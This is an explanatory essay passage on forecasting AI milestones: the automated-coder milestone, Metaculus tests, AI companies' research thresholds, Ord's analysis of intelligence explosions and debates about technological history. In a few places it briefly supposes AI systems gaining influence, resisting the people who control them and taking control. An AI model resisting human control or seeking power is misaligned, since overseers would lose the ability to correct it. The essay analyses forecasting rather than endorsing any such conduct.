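Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the *automated coder*. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in March 2027. A new forecasting model at the end of 2025 put the milestone several years later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median, the date he thinks the milestone is as likely to come before as after, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

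Forecasters often revise these dates, as they should when they get new evidence, and a defined event makes the revisions easy to see. But no company will face the choice in the definition, so a judge would have to guess what a company would do. A company might also prefer AI because it could run a million cheap copies, even if each was a worse engineer than the people it had laid off. More processing capacity could therefore produce an automated coder without any gain in the quality of its thinking.

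The forecasting website Metaculus uses much more concrete tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous sentences
- do better than three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics exam
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

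A harder question about general AI requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test and exams in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model Ferrari. Forecasters' median dates have mostly been in the late 2020s for the easier question and the early 2030s for the harder one.

The criteria for resolving these forecasting questions are fairly clear, but the questions may resolve later or earlier than AI's practical abilities would suggest. An AI system could transform scientific research without meeting the criteria because nobody had tested whether it could assemble a model car, while another could pass every test and still be unable to run a small shop.

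AI companies have set their own thresholds for AI that does AI research. Reaching one is supposed to trigger stronger precautions, such as better security. The table gives the main thresholds as the companies described them in 2025, along with the forecasters' milestones.

| Milestone | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Ability and amount of work |
| Metaculus: weakly general and general AI | Ability |
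| Anthropic: AI can replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Ability |
| Anthropic: AI can fit about two years of past progress into one | Speed of research |
| OpenAI, "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Ability and amount of work |
| OpenAI, "Critical": AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | Ability or speed of research |
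| Google DeepMind: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed of research |
| Google DeepMind: AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Ability and cost |

The companies have so far judged their own models. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not reached its "High" threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's thresholds, and Anthropic concluded the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies have a conflict of interest in making these judgments, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold may require them to spend more on security or delay a product.

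People could also reasonably disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold for speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled sounds much like Anthropic's second threshold. But METR didn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI, and whether the threshold was met also depends on which past years set the normal pace.

These milestones don't measure how much power AI systems have. A company could reach all of them while keeping its systems well confined, and cheap or persuasive AI could gain influence without meeting any. A date for the automated coder is useful to anyone worried about losing control, because it suggests when a great deal of AI labour might become available. Forecasting a date for loss of control also requires predicting what people will let the systems do and whether the systems will resist them.

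### Why the growth curve doesn't contain the date

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that measuring how quickly AI improves itself over a limited period cannot settle whether the process will run away. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid these definitions by using such measurements to calculate when it will.

Let *A* be some measure of AI's ability, and suppose that the rate of progress depends only on the current level of ability, so that Ȧ = f(A). If progress is twice as fast, each small gain takes half as long. The total time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these waits:

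t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the present level of *A* to infinity

If AI keeps improving, growth becomes singular if this total is finite, but not if it is infinite, however fast growth gets. A forecaster can only measure f(A) at values of A that AI has already reached, while whether the total is finite depends on f(A) at all the values beyond them.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year until it reaches 1,000, which takes nearly 14 years. All the measurements up to that point fit exponential growth. The growth rate then starts to rise in proportion to ability, perhaps because the machines can now do a kind of research they couldn't do before. Ability becomes infinite two years after that change.

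It is just as easy to predict an explosion that never happens. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.2, ability reaches about 100 after six years and becomes infinite after ten. Forecasters who measured the exponent perfectly for those six years would expect an explosion in year ten. But if the growth rate then stops rising because nobody can train a new model any faster, ability is only about 15,000 by year ten and stays finite at every later date.

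Growth rates that keep rising don't prove an explosion either. Suppose a measure of ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. After a year of this pattern, ability will be about 310 times its starting level, but it will never become infinite, however long the pattern continues.

Ord still thinks returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion and returns below it are some evidence against. He would also look at how the returns are changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. This seems a good idea, because a company knows how long it takes to train a model much more accurately than anyone knows the exponent in an equation. Measurements of ability are noisy, and near the threshold even a small error can change the forecast from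 an explosion to a fizzle.

The result applies to claims about infinity, so it doesn't rule out forecasts of nearby milestones. Forecasting an automated coder only requires extending the curve slightly past the data. Forecasting when AI would take control requires extending it to a level that nobody has identified, and the curve measures ability rather than power.

### Is this a dispute about history?

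Fisher and Severini think that disagreements about the future of AI are mostly philosophical, and that technical knowledge won't settle them. They divide the participants into *transformationalists*, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and *skeptics*, who doubt it. Each side has to take a position, openly or not, on three questions:

1. Can intelligence be nonbiological, and would we recognise it?
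2. How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

In their view, science can't prove an answer to any of the three, so people rely on their picture of how technology developed in the past.

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about the course of technological progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too, in an *S-curve*. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will level off.

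The two curves are very hard to tell apart at the beginning. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and initially double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. After five years they have reached 31 and 32. After ten years they are at about 506 and 1,023, and the difference is obvious. Modis had this trouble himself in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

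Fisher and Severini also distrust surveys of experts, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* after rejecting the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. They suspect that many of the experts had already absorbed those arguments. Forecasts from people with the same influences are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. In one survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a collection of published forecasts. About 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

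This is a good reason not to take a survey's average date too seriously, but Fisher and Severini go too far when they claim that evidence can't help answer any of the three questions. Chalmers avoids the first by measuring intelligence through behaviour. We can study the second by checking how well people have predicted events ten, twenty or fifty years ahead. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists provides some evidence, though it is only one survey. In it, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first group was wrong, and the last group looks the best so far.

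Forecasters reply more generally that vague events can be replaced with measurable ones. People who disagree completely about the history of technology can still agree on what would count as an automated coder, then wait to see when one arrives. If one side keeps getting these smaller forecasts right, that gives us reason to trust its picture of history more. This approach works well for the next few years of AI progress and is much better than arguing about whether the singularity is near.

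But a measurable event is only worth forecasting if it is connected to the one people care about, and chess shows that this connection can be weak. Muehlhauser quotes an account of young AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who believed that great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence. Chess gave them a clear milestone that could be observed and judged impartially. A computer reached it in 1997, but that computer could do almost nothing except play chess. Today's forecasters have better reasons to think that an automated coder would speed up AI research, since writing software is part of the job. They have much less evidence about whether it would bring AI any closer to control.
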